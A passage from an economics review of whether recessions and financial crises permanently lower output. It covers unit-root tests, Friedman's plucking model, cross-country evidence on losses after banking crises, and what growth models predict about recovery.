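A single trend line also gives an odd picture of recent American history. Measured against a trend fitted from 1870 to 1994, the economy was below trend for most of the period from the Second World War until 1963, above it for the next twenty years, and about 8% below it in 1994. Yet the 1960s were a boom, the 1970s were a poor decade, and in 1994 the Federal Reserve was worried about inflation because the economy was near full employment. This is good evidence against one unchanging trend, but weaker evidence that recessions do lasting damage. American growth fell from 3.9% a year before 1973 to 2.4% afterwards, and that slowdown would produce the same picture even if recessions did no lasting damage.

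### The 2009 forecast and its aftermath

The argument became public in early 2009, when the incoming Obama administration forecast a strong recovery. *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected* (Cushman, 2016) describes the exchange that followed on economists' blogs. Greg Mankiw argued that output probably has a unit root, which made a strong rebound doubtful. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the shocks behind this recession were temporary, though Krugman accepted that some shocks are permanent. Menzie Chinn ran tests on data from 1967 to 2008 and rejected the unit root.

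DeLong and Krugman were right to ask what kind of shock had hit the economy, but the strong recovery they expected from their answer did not come. Mankiw's doubts were therefore justified. A unit root was a weak reason for them, though, because output with a unit root can still rebound if the latest shock was mostly temporary. The forecast could also have failed because American growth was already slowing before the crisis, as Fernald and colleagues believe.

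Cushman also examined why published tests of postwar American output disagree. Of the 33 results he collected, 12 rejected a unit root. The results disagree because some tests reject too often and because economists ran so many tests. Ten unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests on the same data are closely related, which lowers that chance, but it would still be 16% if the correlation between them were 0.8.

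To correct for both problems, Cushman ran 42 tests on data from 1947 to 2007 and compared the results with those from thousands of simulated histories with a unit root. The real results were not unusual. Taken together, results at least as unfavourable to a unit root occurred in 13% to 53% of the simulated histories, depending on which unit-root model generated them. Cushman acknowledges that this is not strong evidence for a unit root, since even 42 tests may lack the power to detect a slow return to trend.

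Cushman's comparison of recoveries is more informative. American output more or less returned to its earlier trend after the recessions that began in 1969, 1980 and 1981, but not after those that began in 1973, 1990 and 2007. The result after the 2001 recession was ambiguous. Cushman then tested how well different models would have forecast output over the five years after each recession, or until the next recession if that came sooner.

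| Assumption of the model | Average forecast error, seven recessions | Without the 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of shock, told apart by consumption | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Both kinds, in a fixed blend | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| All shocks permanent | 2.5–2.6% | 2.8–2.9% |
| All shocks temporary | 2.8–4.4% | 2.0–2.6% |

Assuming that all shocks are permanent does better than assuming that all are temporary only if the 2007 recession is included. The model in the first row does best either way. Cochrane developed it in 1994 from an idea in *Multivariate Estimates of the Permanent Components of GNP and Stock Prices* (Cochrane and Sbordone, 1988). If households spend a stable share of their income in the long run, consumption and output must have the same permanent component. Households that expect a loss of income to last cut their spending, while those that expect it to pass save less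 instead. A fall in output without a fall in consumption is therefore a sign that output will rebound. Cochrane now considers this a better way to tell whether shocks are permanent than his variance ratio. But the model's record is less impressive than the table suggests, because five of the seven recessions had already happened when he published it.

### From averages to particular shocks

The recoveries in Cushman's sample suggest why the search for a single value of *ρ* was unlikely to succeed. A test on GDP alone estimates the average persistence of all movements in output, from a strike or a cold winter to the collapse of the banking system. If some shocks last and others fade, that average may describe none of them. The average also mostly reflects ordinary quarters, because there are so many of them. Cerra and colleagues criticize the whole literature for treating all fluctuations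 as the product of one process, when people usually want to know about major events such as the Depression, the financial crisis or the pandemic.

Some economists responded by building models in which recessions and expansions behave differently. Others studied specific types of shock, such as banking crises, wars or disasters, by listing cases in many countries and measuring what happened to output after each one. One country's postwar history contains perhaps a dozen recessions and one or two severe crises, which is too few to compare types of event, but a hundred or more countries provide enough. However, the researcher again has to estimate the path output would have taken without the shock.

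## Are deep recessions followed by fast rebounds?

In 1964, Milton Friedman suggested that recessions and expansions behave differently. His plucking model predicts that a deep recession will be followed by an equally large recovery. The model fits American unemployment well, but it fits output less well, especially outside the United States.

### The plucking model

Friedman compared output to an elastic string lightly stuck to the underside of a board. The board represents the most an economy can produce with its resources and methods, and it slopes upwards because the economy grows. Occasionally something plucks the string downwards with unpredictable force. The string then returns to the board but can't rise above it.

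Output is usually thought to rise above its trend in booms and fall below it in recessions, but in Friedman's model it can only be at its ceiling or below it. The depth of a recession therefore determines the size of the recovery, but the size of the recovery doesn't help predict the next recession. Suppose unemployment is 4% at full employment and rises to 6%, 10% and 7% in three successive recessions. The recoveries bring falls of 2, 6 and 3 points, each matching the rise before it, but the smallest recovery comes just before the worst recession.

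Friedman checked the idea against an index of American business activity from 1879 to 1961, excluding the war years. He ranked contractions and expansions by size and calculated how closely the rankings matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The figure was 0.86 between contractions and the expansions that followed them, but only 0.10 between expansions and the contractions that followed them. Friedman (1993) reported in *The "Plucking Model" of Business Fluctuations Revisited* that another quarter-century of data supported the model. But his original index was already adjusted for trend, so it could not show clearly whether recessions lower the trend itself.

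Friedman thought this pattern counted against theories that blame deep depressions on the excesses of the boom before them. If output was at a ceiling before a recession, and not above a sustainable level, the pre-recession peak is a fair starting point for the counterfactual path used to measure losses. Garrison (1996), in *Friedman's "Plucking Model"*, objects that figures for total output can hide an unsustainable boom, because cheap credit may draw resources into the wrong investments without raising total output much. The damage then appears only when those projects fail. Friedman's correlations can't rule this out, but such a boom would not inflate the starting point much, because it hardly raises total output.

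### What happens to unemployment

Unemployment is easier to test than output because it has no steady upward trend, so researchers don't have to estimate a counterfactual path. In *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019) used monthly US unemployment figures from January 1948 to February 2020. They used an algorithm to pick out the major highs and lows and ignore small fluctuations, identifying ten contractions, each followed by an expansion. They then measured how well the size of one phase predicts the size of the next.

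| Prediction | Change in the next phase for each extra point | Standard error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in unemployment, from the rise before it | 1.12 points | 0.33 | 59% |
| Rise in unemployment, from the fall before it | −0.38 points | 0.27 | 22% |

The estimate in the first row is close to the one-for-one relationship that Friedman's model implies, though with only ten recessions the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.9. The estimate in the second row is not statistically different from zero.

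A strong relationship in the first row would be unsurprising on its own, because a rise in unemployment and the fall after it share the same peak, and an unusually high peak makes both of them large. But an expansion and the next contraction share the same low point in unemployment, so their sizes would also be related if unemployment swung evenly around an average. The absence of that relationship favours Friedman's model, because it suggests that the low points vary much less than the peaks.

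Dupraz and colleagues also tested a "forest fire" theory, in which weak firms and poorly matched jobs build up during a long expansion and make the next recession worse. They found no sign of this. The three longest expansions in their sample that ended in a recession, those of the 1960s, 1980s and 1990s, were each followed by a fairly mild one.

Dating the highs and lows of unemployment requires some judgement. For example, Dupraz and colleagues treat the two American recessions of 1980 to 1982 as one. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on their paper, Pflueger asks whether a recovery is complete when unemployment returns to its old low or when it reaches a new one. The paper uses the new low, which is the better choice because stopping at the old low would automatically make the fall in unemployment in every completed recovery equal to the rise before it.

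A large recovery can still be slow. In the same data, unemployment rose by 1.9 percentage points a year in contractions and fell by only 0.9 points a year in expansions. At those rates, unemployment takes a little over two and a half years to rise 5 points and almost six years to fall back. The recovery from the financial crisis took even longer, although unemployment fell much faster after the pandemic layoffs of 2020. Because recoveries are slow, the next recession may begin before the recovery is complete. Fatás argues in *The Elusive State of Full Employment* that many American expansions end before the economy reaches full employment.

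### Why wages matter

Dupraz and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how firms set wages. Employers readily raise pay when business is good but rarely cut it when business is bad, so good news for firms mostly raises wages, while bad news mostly raises unemployment.

Their model assumes that money wages never fall. If *w*ₜ is the real wage, meaning the wage adjusted for inflation, then

*w*ₜ = the larger of *w*ₜ* and *w*ₜ₋₁ ÷ (1 + inflation)

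where *w*ₜ* is the wage that firms and workers would agree on if pay could move freely. Suppose the real wage is 100 and a shock lowers *w** to 95. With inflation at 2%, a pay freeze brings the real wage down to 98.0 after one year, 96.1 after two and 94.2 after three. So for more than two years labour costs too much, and firms hire less and lay people off. With inflation at 4%, the real wage falls below 95 during the second year.

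In the model, unemployed workers can't easily offer to work for less, because finding an employer takes time and effort. Once a worker and a firm have found each other, the worker has some bargaining power and no longer needs to undercut anyone. Unemployment falls slowly because most new jobs end quickly, so people who lose a stable job typically go through several short ones before they find another that lasts.

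The model reproduces the American pattern, unlike a standard version in which wages rise and fall equally slowly. Its policy implications are less certain. In standard models, preventing recessions also prevents booms, so average unemployment hardly changes. In this model, removing all economy-wide shocks lowers average unemployment from 5.7% to 3.8%. In an earlier version by Dupraz and colleagues, which matched much the same facts, it fell only from 5.8% to 4.6%. The direction of the effect follows from the asymmetry in wages, but its size depends heavily on the model's details.

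### Does output bounce back?

Economists have analysed output with regime-switching models, in which the economy moves between states, such as expansion and recession, that researchers must infer from the data. In the best-known version, published by James Hamilton in 1989, average growth is positive in one state and negative in the other. According to Cerra and colleagues, his estimates for the postwar United States imply that a typical recession permanently lowers output by 3%.

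The loss is permanent in large part because of the model's design. Suppose output normally grows by 0.8% a quarter and shrinks by 0.2% in each quarter of recession. After three quarters of recession, it is 3% below its path. It then grows by 0.8% a quarter again and stays 3% below, because the model has no state for a fast recovery. Hamilton estimated the size of the loss from data, but the model made it unlikely that he would find output regaining it.

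Later researchers used models that could detect a rebound. In 1993 Paul Beaudry and Gary Koop added a variable that measures how far output is below its previous peak. It is zero in an expansion and grows as a recession deepens. If growth tends to be faster when the variable is large, output recovers part of a deep fall. Beaudry and Koop found that large negative shocks were much less persistent than small negative ones or positive ones. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Friedman's Plucking Model of Business Fluctuations*, built a model that allows for both plucks and ordinary shocks to a shifting trend, and concluded that plucks describe American GDP well. However, their model has the opposite bias to Hamilton's. It assumes that the special effect of recessions is temporary, so it is poorly suited to detecting a lasting one.

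Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Jeremy Piger avoided both assumptions in 2005 by adding a "bounce-back" term to Hamilton's model. In simplified form,

growth = normal growth − *a* (if the economy is now in recession) + *b* × (number of the last *m* quarters spent in recession)

Each quarter of recession lowers output by *a* immediately and raises it by *b* in each of the next *m* quarters, so the permanent loss per quarter of recession is *a* − *mb*. Suppose *a* is 1% and *m* is 6. If *b* is zero, a three-quarter recession permanently lowers output by 3%, as in the earlier example. If *b* is 0.15%, the same recession permanently lowers output by 0.3%, and if *b* is 0.02%, by 2.6%. Depending on the value of *b* estimated from the data, the model can therefore imply a full recovery, no recovery or anything in between.

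For the United States, Kim, Morley and Piger found a substantial bounce-back and only a small permanent loss. In other countries the bounce-back was very small, which implies large permanent losses. Cerra and colleagues conclude that the evidence for rebounds is specific to the United States. Friedman's other prediction, that the size of an expansion does not affect the recession that follows, has more international support. Cerra and Saxena found this in a sample of 192 countries, and found that the length of an expansion had no effect either.

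The international result is important because most of the evidence for the plucking model comes from one country. But it doesn't prove that recessions caused the output losses, because a gradual slowdown could look like a series of weak recoveries in a model that assumes a fixed normal growth rate.

*Deep Recessions, Fast Recoveries, and Financial Crises* (Bordo and Haubrich, 2013) compared recoveries over many American business cycles and found that rapid ones generally followed recessions with financial crises. There were three exceptions: the recoveries of the 1930s, the early 1990s and the years after 2009, the last of which the paper suggests was partly due to weak house-building. Two of the three followed the worst American slumps of the past century, so the rule failed in cases where people would most want to rely on it. The result also depends on how the paper defines a financial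 crisis and how much of the recovery it counts, since an economy can grow quickly for a year after a recession and still remain well below its earlier trend.

### A ceiling that moves

American unemployment rose from 4.4% in late 2006 to 10% in October 2009, then fell to 3.5% by February 2020. In 2017, when unemployment was back at its 2006 low, output was still about 9% below the path the CBO had projected ten years earlier. According to a Mises Wire summary, Ryan Murphy argued in 2015 that the plucking model had failed after the financial crisis. His judgement was premature for unemployment, but it still looks right for output if we assume that the ceiling on output kept rising at its old rate.

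Unemployment can recover fully without output doing so because it is only one part of what determines output:

output = working-age population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate) × output per worker

Suppose a recession raises unemployment from 5% to 10%, and it later returns to 5%. By then, participation has fallen from 66% to 64%, and output per worker is 5% lower than it would have been. Output is then 7.9% below its counterfactual path, even though the unemployment rate has fully recovered. People who give up looking for work help lower that rate, because they no longer count as unemployed.

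Friedman's model doesn't require the ceiling on output to follow a straight line. He allowed for an uneven ceiling, and Cerra and colleagues note that one could add random shocks to the trend. The model is incompatible with hysteresis only if we also assume that recessions never lower the ceiling.

A rebound is therefore weak evidence of a return to trend. If one-third of every fall in output is permanent, the economy regains 4 points after a 6% fall and 8 points after a 12% fall. Deeper recessions then lead to larger rebounds, as Friedman predicted, but output never returns to the path it would have followed without the recession. There is good evidence from the United States that idle workers find jobs again, but showing a return to trend also requires evidence that the ceiling on output kept rising as before.

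Economists who believe that recessions do lasting damage can accept that rebounds happen, but they must show that the recession lowered potential output. Whether it did so in the United States after 2009 is disputed, because Fernald and colleagues think growth in potential output had begun to slow before the crisis.

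## Does output stay low after financial crises, and why?

In a banking crisis, many of a country's banks fail or need rescuing at about the same time. Seven years later, output is on average about 10% below its earlier trend. The loss varies widely between countries, and the crisis may not have caused all of it. Growth may already have been slowing, or a borrowing boom may have led to both the crisis and the weak years that followed.

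### How much output do countries lose?

The best-known estimates come from *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008), which covers 190 countries. The paper found lasting losses of about 5% of output after balance-of-payments crises, 10% after banking crises and 15% when both struck together. In a balance-of-payments crisis, a country runs short of foreign currency, and its own currency usually loses much of its value. Output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises.

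Cerra and Saxena estimated how growth in one year depends on growth in earlier years and on whether a crisis has begun. They then ran this equation forward with and without a crisis to find the difference in output. Teulings and Zubanov (2010), in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth*, object that such a model assumes the effects of a crisis fade at the same speed as those of any other shock. If most shocks last, the model predicts that crises do too. In one of their examples, the effect of a crisis disappears after a year, but the model implies that it shrinks by little more than a third each year. A 10% loss that had vanished by the second year would appear to be 6% in that year and 4% in the next.

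Teulings and Zubanov instead estimated the loss separately for each number of years after a crisis. For the five-year loss, they compared output five years after a crisis with the output expected from the country's starting position. This method is less precise, but it doesn't assume how quickly the effects of a crisis fade. Using data on 99 countries and 89 banking crises between 1974 and 2001, they still found a loss of up to 10% after five years, with little sign of recovery afterwards. The loss was 14% in Africa and 6% elsewhere, so the worldwide average may be a poor guide to rich countries.

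*What's the Damage*, by Abiad, Balakrishnan and colleagues, extends a 2009 International Monetary Fund (IMF) study and measures losses after 88 banking crises from the early 1970s to 2002 against each country's own trend. For each crisis, they fitted a trend to seven years of output per head, stopping three years before the crisis to exclude any final boom or slump. Seven years after the crisis, output had fallen by an average of 10% relative to that trend. The loss after currency crises was about a third as large.

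Growth recovered after banking crises. In the fourth to seventh years after a crisis, it averaged only 0.2 percentage points a year less than before, well within the margin of error. On average, output therefore stayed below its old trend but grew at about its old rate. Few countries were close to the average, however. The middle half of the cases ranged from a 26% loss to a 6% gain, and more than a quarter of the countries ended up above their old trend.

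Abiad and colleagues' six example countries show the same variety. Japan and Thailand grew more slowly after their 1997 crises and fell further behind their earlier trends. Sweden after 1991 and Korea after 1997 regained their old growth rates but not the lost output. Turkey eventually returned to its trend after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico rose above its trend after its 1994 crisis.

Some of these differences come from the benchmark. Mexico's trend covers roughly 1984 to 1991, when the country was still struggling with the 1982 debt crisis, so later output could easily exceed it. Thailand's covers the boom of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which probably could not have lasted even without a crisis. The European Commission economists writing for VoxEU counted Sweden as a full recovery. The average loss depends less on the benchmark. Abiad and colleagues got similar results when they used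 a longer trend, a later end date or the IMF's pre-crisis forecasts.

In a 2014 study summarized by Cerra and colleagues, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff measured how long countries took to regain their earlier income per head after 100 banking crises, 63 of them in advanced economies. Recovery took about eight years on average, with a median of six and a half. In more than 40% of cases, output fell a second time before the recovery was complete. If income per head would otherwise have grown 2% a year, a country that regains its old level after eight years is still about 15% below where it would have been.

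The crises of 2007 to 2009 were worse than most earlier ones. Abiad and colleagues found that by 2012, output in the 25 affected countries was on average 17% below trend, and only Mongolia had returned to trend. Five years after earlier crises, the average shortfall was 9%, and about a third of countries had returned to trend. The nearest precedent is the Great Depression, when world output was 27% below its earlier trend in 1936, although growth had returned to its old rate by 1934.

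According to the NBER digest *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries*, Laurence Ball found that potential output in the 23 countries he studied was 8.4% below its pre-crisis path in 2015, a loss roughly the size of the German economy. In most countries potential output had fallen almost as much as actual output, which Ball took as a sign of strong hysteresis. But official estimates of potential output follow actual output down even in a temporary slump, so the two would have fallen together whether or not the damage was lasting.

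The losses persisted for several years. The IMF (2018) found a correlation of about 0.9 between how far countries were from their pre-crisis paths in 2011–13 and how far they were in 2015–17. Countries that were far behind in the first period were usually far behind in the second. However, the correlation is weak evidence about whether they were catching up, because it would be just as high if every country had halved its gap.

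### Are the usual estimates too high?

Researchers usually compile lists of banking crises years later and rely partly on judgement. If they know that a deep slump followed an episode of banking trouble, they may be more likely to call it a crisis, which would exaggerate the average loss.

Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, avoided this problem by using assessments written at the time. They graded the severity of financial distress in 24 advanced economies from 1967 to 2012, instead of sorting each year into crisis or no crisis. Output fell after a crisis and stayed lower, but the average loss was moderate. Its size depended heavily on the statistical model and which countries and years they included.

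An earlier version of the paper, *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, used data through 2007 and described the losses as "often temporary". The later version, with five more years of data, describes the average loss as persistent. The crises that began in 2007 and 2008 therefore probably account for much of the evidence of lasting damage in rich countries. Those crises were closely connected, so they are not fully independent cases.

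One reason for the variation is how much governments and central banks could do in response. In *Why Some Times Are Different* (2017), Romer and Romer find that countries fare better if they enter a crisis with interest rates high enough to cut or public debt low enough to allow more borrowing. These countries use monetary and fiscal policy more aggressively, and their financial distress ends sooner. Similarly, Abiad and colleagues found that raising government consumption by 1% of GDP went with an output loss about 1.5 percentage points smaller seven years later. Neither result proves that policy caused the better outcomes, since countries with low debt may also be better governed, and a milder slump makes higher spending easier to afford.

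### Did the crises cause the losses?

A slowdown in growth can cause a banking crisis. Suppose firms and households borrow on the assumption that incomes will grow 3% a year, which would make them 34% higher in ten years. If growth turns out to be 1%, incomes rise by only 10%, and many borrowers can't repay. Banks then fail, but output would have fallen below its old trend even if the government had rescued every bank.

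Some evidence supports this explanation. Cerra and Saxena found that growth forecasts were too optimistic before financial crises. In the IMF data, output already averaged about 3% below trend in the three years before a banking crisis. That shortfall also counts against the idea that the measured losses mainly reflect a boom just before the crisis.

But a slowdown that began before the crisis cannot easily explain the timing of the losses. If growth had stayed slow, output would have kept falling further below the old trend. Instead, it fell sharply until about the third year after the crisis, and then the average gap stopped widening. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting slowdown of about one percentage point a year, but the abrupt drop suggests that the crisis itself caused much of the loss.

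A credit boom could also cause both the crisis and the later weakness. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2008 and, according to Cerra and colleagues, found that expansions with more borrowing led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries, whether or not a financial crisis occurred. Researchers who compare crisis and non-crisis recessions could therefore mistake the effects of heavy debt for the effects of bank failures. But Stijn Claessens, Ayhan Kose and Marco Terrones found no effect of credit on the length of recessions, so the evidence is mixed.

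In the IMF data, countries that had been investing a larger share of GDP before the crisis lost more output afterward, whether the money came from domestic savings or from abroad. Abiad and colleagues suggest that some of this investment was wasteful, in which case part of the loss might have occurred gradually without a crisis. A rise in credit relative to the country's own history did not predict the size of the loss.

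Blanchard and colleagues sorted their 122 recessions by likely cause. The table gives averages across their different ways of estimating the trend.

| Type of recession | Number | Share with output below trend 3–7 years later | Same share in all other recessions | Share with a widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a financial crisis | 23 | 83% | 66% | 35% |
| With an oil-price rise | 18 | 90% | 65% | 76% |
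| With rising inflation | 77 | 72% | 63% | 34% |
| After deliberate interest-rate rises to cut inflation | 28 | 63% | 70% | 20% |

Financial crises made a lasting shortfall more likely, but the difference from other recessions is only about four of the 23 cases. Most of the oil-price recessions happened in the 1970s, when growth was slowing in much of the rich world. That slowdown probably explains many of the widening gaps.

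Blanchard and colleagues cite two earlier findings as evidence that expectations of weaker growth caused some of the recessions: American productivity growth tends to weaken before a recession begins, and firms build up too much capital during expansions. Both would happen if firms were slow to notice that growth had slowed.

The last row is their main evidence for hysteresis, but with only 28 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 45% and 80%. Most of these recessions were also in the 1980s, so other events of that decade could have affected many of them.

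### Can weak demand alone do lasting damage?

If a temporary fall in spending leaves output lower many years later, slower technological progress cannot fully explain lasting losses. Changes in interest rates are a natural way to test this, but central banks usually change rates in response to the economy, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of the change with the effects of whatever prompted it.

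Jordà, Taylor and Sanjay Singh tried to solve this problem in 2020 by studying countries with fixed exchange rates. If Denmark fixes its currency to the euro and lets money flow freely across its borders, it has to follow the euro area's interest rates. Otherwise investors would move their money to wherever it earned more, which would tend to push the exchange rate away from its fixed level. When the euro area raises rates for its own reasons, Danish rates go up even if nothing in the Danish economy calls for it.

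Jordà and his co-authors applied this idea to 17 countries over 125 years. As Cerra and colleagues report, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates left output about 6% lower twelve years later, or about 2.5% lower in the data since the Second World War. Capital and total factor productivity both grew more slowly after the rate rise.

These effects are surprisingly large. If they grow in proportion to the rate rise, an increase of four percentage points would reduce output by 10% even on the smaller estimate, as much as an average banking crisis. The result also depends heavily on the period, as the difference between the two estimates shows. And the method is valid only if the foreign rate rise affects the country solely through its own interest rates, which would not be true if a slump abroad also reduced its exports. Lower exports would still be a fall in demand, so they would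 not undermine the case for hysteresis, but a worldwide supply shock that raised interest rates everywhere would.

Other evidence conflicts with these results. Coibion and colleagues found that interest-rate changes had only temporary effects on American GDP. Furlanetto and colleagues found permanent effects in 2025, but these came through employment and investment. Their finding supports the claim that weak demand can do lasting damage, but not that it does so by slowing productivity.

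Government budget cuts offer another test. Fatás and Lawrence Summers studied advanced economies that cut spending or raised taxes after the financial crisis. According to Cerra and colleagues, the countries that did this most lost much more output, and the losses were still visible seven years later. But governments in the deepest trouble often had the least choice about cutting, so the original crisis may explain some of the difference. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that demand shocks can lower output for a decade or so. It is much weaker on whether the loss is permanent and how large it is.

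### Lost investment and tight credit

Abiad and colleagues also measured which parts of the economy were responsible for the losses. They used the formula

output per head = total factor productivity × (capital per worker)^0.35 × employment rate × participation rate

where the employment rate is the share of the labour force in work. They had enough data to do this for 27 crises. Seven years later, lower employment, less capital per worker and lower total factor productivity each accounted for about a third of the loss. The participation rate hardly changed.

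Total factor productivity fell sharply at first, probably because firms kept more workers than they needed, and then partly recovered. By the seventh year its shortfall was no longer statistically different from zero. Employment fell and stayed low. Capital per worker kept falling further behind its trend because investment was still about 30% below trend after seven years. Capital recovers slowly because each year's investment is small compared with the existing stock. Under the formula, capital per worker must be about 8% below trend to reduce output by 3%.

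Investment falls partly because firms have fewer customers and partly because a banking crisis makes it harder for them to borrow. Banks that have lost money lend less and are stricter about whom they lend to. Falling property prices make this worse, because firms often use property as security for loans. If a bank will lend up to 80% of a building's value, and that value falls from $1 million to $700,000, the firm's borrowing limit falls from $800,000 to $560,000, even if its business is as good as before.

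Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer tested how much credit mattered by comparing firms after 2008. Cerra and colleagues report that productivity grew much more slowly after the crisis in firms that had entered it with weak finances than in stronger firms. This difference explained about a third of the slowdown in productivity growth within firms. It was larger in countries where credit had tightened more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, which suggests that lack of credit was a cause and not just a sign of bad management. The weaker firms also cut back on innovation, which could lower productivity for much longer than a delay in buying machines. But comparisons between firms can overstate the loss to the economy, because stronger competitors may take over some of the business that weak firms lose.

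### Workers who don't come back

People who lose their jobs in a recession often earn less for many years. Some of their skills were useful only to their old employer, others fade while they are out of work, and new employers may treat a long gap in employment as a bad sign. People who leave school or university during a recession also tend to earn less long afterwards.

It is harder to show that this lowers a whole country's output. American employment remained low for years after 2009, but an ageing population would also have reduced it. Danny Yagan addressed this problem in 2019 by comparing places within the United States, since ageing and other nationwide changes affected all of them. According to Cerra and colleagues, he found that each extra percentage point rise in local unemployment between 2007 and 2009 lowered the share of working-age people in work by more than 0.3 points, and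 the effect persisted. If unemployment rose by eight points in one city and four in another, that share would be more than 1.2 points lower in the first city.

Yagan thought the most likely causes were workers' loss of skills and continuing weak demand for labour in the worst-hit places. Only the loss of skills means that workers have become less productive. If employers in a city aren't hiring, stronger demand could still bring people back to work. The comparison also can't be used to measure the national loss, because some jobs may have moved from badly hit cities to others.

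Another explanation, unrelated to damage from recessions, is the end of a long rise in American women's employment rate relative to men's. For decades after the 1970s, this rise helped total employment recover quickly after each recession. Masao Fukui, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that recoveries became slower partly because the rise was ending.

Europe's experience in the 1980s suggests that employment can eventually recover even from severe damage. Unemployment there stayed high long after the recessions of the 1970s. Blanchard and Summers attributed this partly to wage bargaining by unions, which mainly represented people who still had jobs and so could press for higher pay instead of wages low enough for firms to hire the unemployed. Yet European unemployment later fell a long way. Cerra and colleagues also point out that workers whose careers a recession has damaged eventually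 retire, and younger people replace them. This takes decades, but it means lost skills and early departures from the labour force are unlikely to lower employment permanently.

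## What do growth models predict after an interruption?

Damage to workers' careers fades as they retire, so a permanent loss of output would need another cause. Growth models, which economists use to explain why output rises over decades, suggest what that cause could be. In the standard model, if a country loses machines and buildings, its output eventually returns to its old path. Whether a country can recover from lost years of research depends on how new discoveries build on old ones, and economists disagree about that. Four simple models cover most of the possibilities: one each by Robert Solow, Paul Romer and Charles Jones, and one by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps.

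### Rebuilding lost capital

In Solow's model of 1956, output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and technology *A*:

*Y* = *K*^α × (*AL*)^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about one-third. If a disaster destroys half the capital stock and nothing else, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, of its previous level. The loss is 21% rather than 50% because the country still has its workers and know-how.

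Suppose the workforce grows 1% a year (*n*), technology improves 2% a year (*g*), and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year (δ). To keep the country on its long-run path, annual investment must equal 8% of the capital stock, 5% to replace what wears out and 3% to keep up with growth. After the disaster, investment falls by 21% along with output, but the capital stock has halved, so investment now equals 12.7% of the remaining capital. Capital therefore grows 4.7 percentage points faster than usual and output about 1.6 points faster. Growth gradually returns to normal as the country rebuilds.

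We can find the speed of recovery in the same way. When capital is 1% below its path, output and investment are only 0.33% below theirs, so the ratio of investment to capital is 0.67% higher than usual. Since the usual ratio is 8%, the extra investment closes about 5.3% of the gap in a year, and at that rate half the gap closes in 13 years. The general formula for the rate is (1−α)(*n* + *g* + δ). West Germany closed half of its gap within 12 years of the Second World War, according to *Using the Solow Growth Model*, a draft textbook chapter, though its output had fallen much further than the loss of capital alone could explain.

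Comparisons between countries usually suggest a slower recovery. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) used data from 1960 to 1985 to estimate how quickly countries close the gap to their own long-run paths, allowing for differences in investment, population growth and schooling. They estimated that the gap shrinks by 1.4% a year in a sample of 98 countries and by 2.0% a year among 22 rich ones. At 2% a year, half the gap takes about 35 years to close.

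Mankiw, Romer and Weil explain slow convergence by counting skills as a second kind of capital. If machines and skills each have a share of one-third, the convergence rate becomes (1 − 2/3)(*n* + *g* + δ), which is 2% a year if *n* + *g* + δ is 6%, as they assume. In this version, skills fall behind even if the disaster harms nobody, because a poorer country spends less on education.

The table shows how far output remains below its path after half the capital stock is lost. The calculation applies each rate to the shortfall in the ratio of capital to output, which closes at a constant rate in Solow's model.

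| Years after the loss | Gap closing at 5.3% a year | Gap closing at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% |
| 5 | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 7% | 13% |
| 30 | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | 1% | 7% |

The slower rate probably understates how fast a country recovers when it has lost only capital. Mankiw and his co-authors acknowledge that permanent differences in technology between countries would push their estimates towards zero. McQuinn and Whelan's *Conditional Convergence Revisited* shows that random shocks to technology also make the usual estimates too low. A country whose technology has declined stays behind however much it invests, and the usual method wrongly counts this as slow rebuilding.

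Solow's model predicts that growth is fastest at the start of a recovery, but Alonso-Carrera, Bouché and de Miguel (2021), in *Revisiting the process of aggregate growth recovery after a capital destruction*, note that growth in some countries peaked several years after a war ended. They suggest that wars also destroy trust and social networks, which people need time to rebuild.

Solow's model predicts a full recovery only if technology keeps improving at its old rate throughout. The model does not explain why technology would do so, because it takes technology as given, as McQuinn and Whelan point out in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross-Country Growth Dynamics*. If the disaster also held technology back, the ratio of capital to output would return to normal, but output would stay below its old path.

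### Losing years of research

Romer's model of 1990 treats new technology as the result of deliberate research. In its simplest form, knowledge *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = θ*LA*

where *L* is now the number of researchers and θ measures how productive they are. The growth rate of knowledge is therefore θ*L*, which depends only on research effort.

Suppose that rate is 1.33% a year and all research stops for five years. When research restarts, knowledge is 6.4% below the path it would have followed. It grows at 1.33% a year again, but stays 6.4% below that path, or five years behind, permanently. This is because the size of each discovery depends on how much people already know, so researchers with 6.4% less knowledge to build on add 6.4% less each year. To catch up, the country would have to do more research than it had planned, for example by employing 20% more researchers for 25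 years.

Cerra and colleagues describe a family of models with this property, which differ mainly in whether growth comes from research, education, experience at work or investment. In the "AK" version, output is proportional to capital because each firm's investment also spreads know-how to others. Losing half the capital stock therefore halves output permanently. In Solow's model, output falls 21% at first but eventually recovers fully. It recovers because each extra machine adds less than the one before, so a country short of machines gains a lot from new ones, an advantage it doesn't have in the AK model.

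Economists did not choose proportional growth because they had evidence that interruptions do permanent damage. They chose it because it allows growth to continue indefinitely without an outside source of new technology. Cerra and colleagues discuss a model by Philipp Engler and Juha Tervala in which this assumption is easy to relax. Workers learn on the job, and

next year's skills = (this year's skills)^φ × an amount that depends on employment

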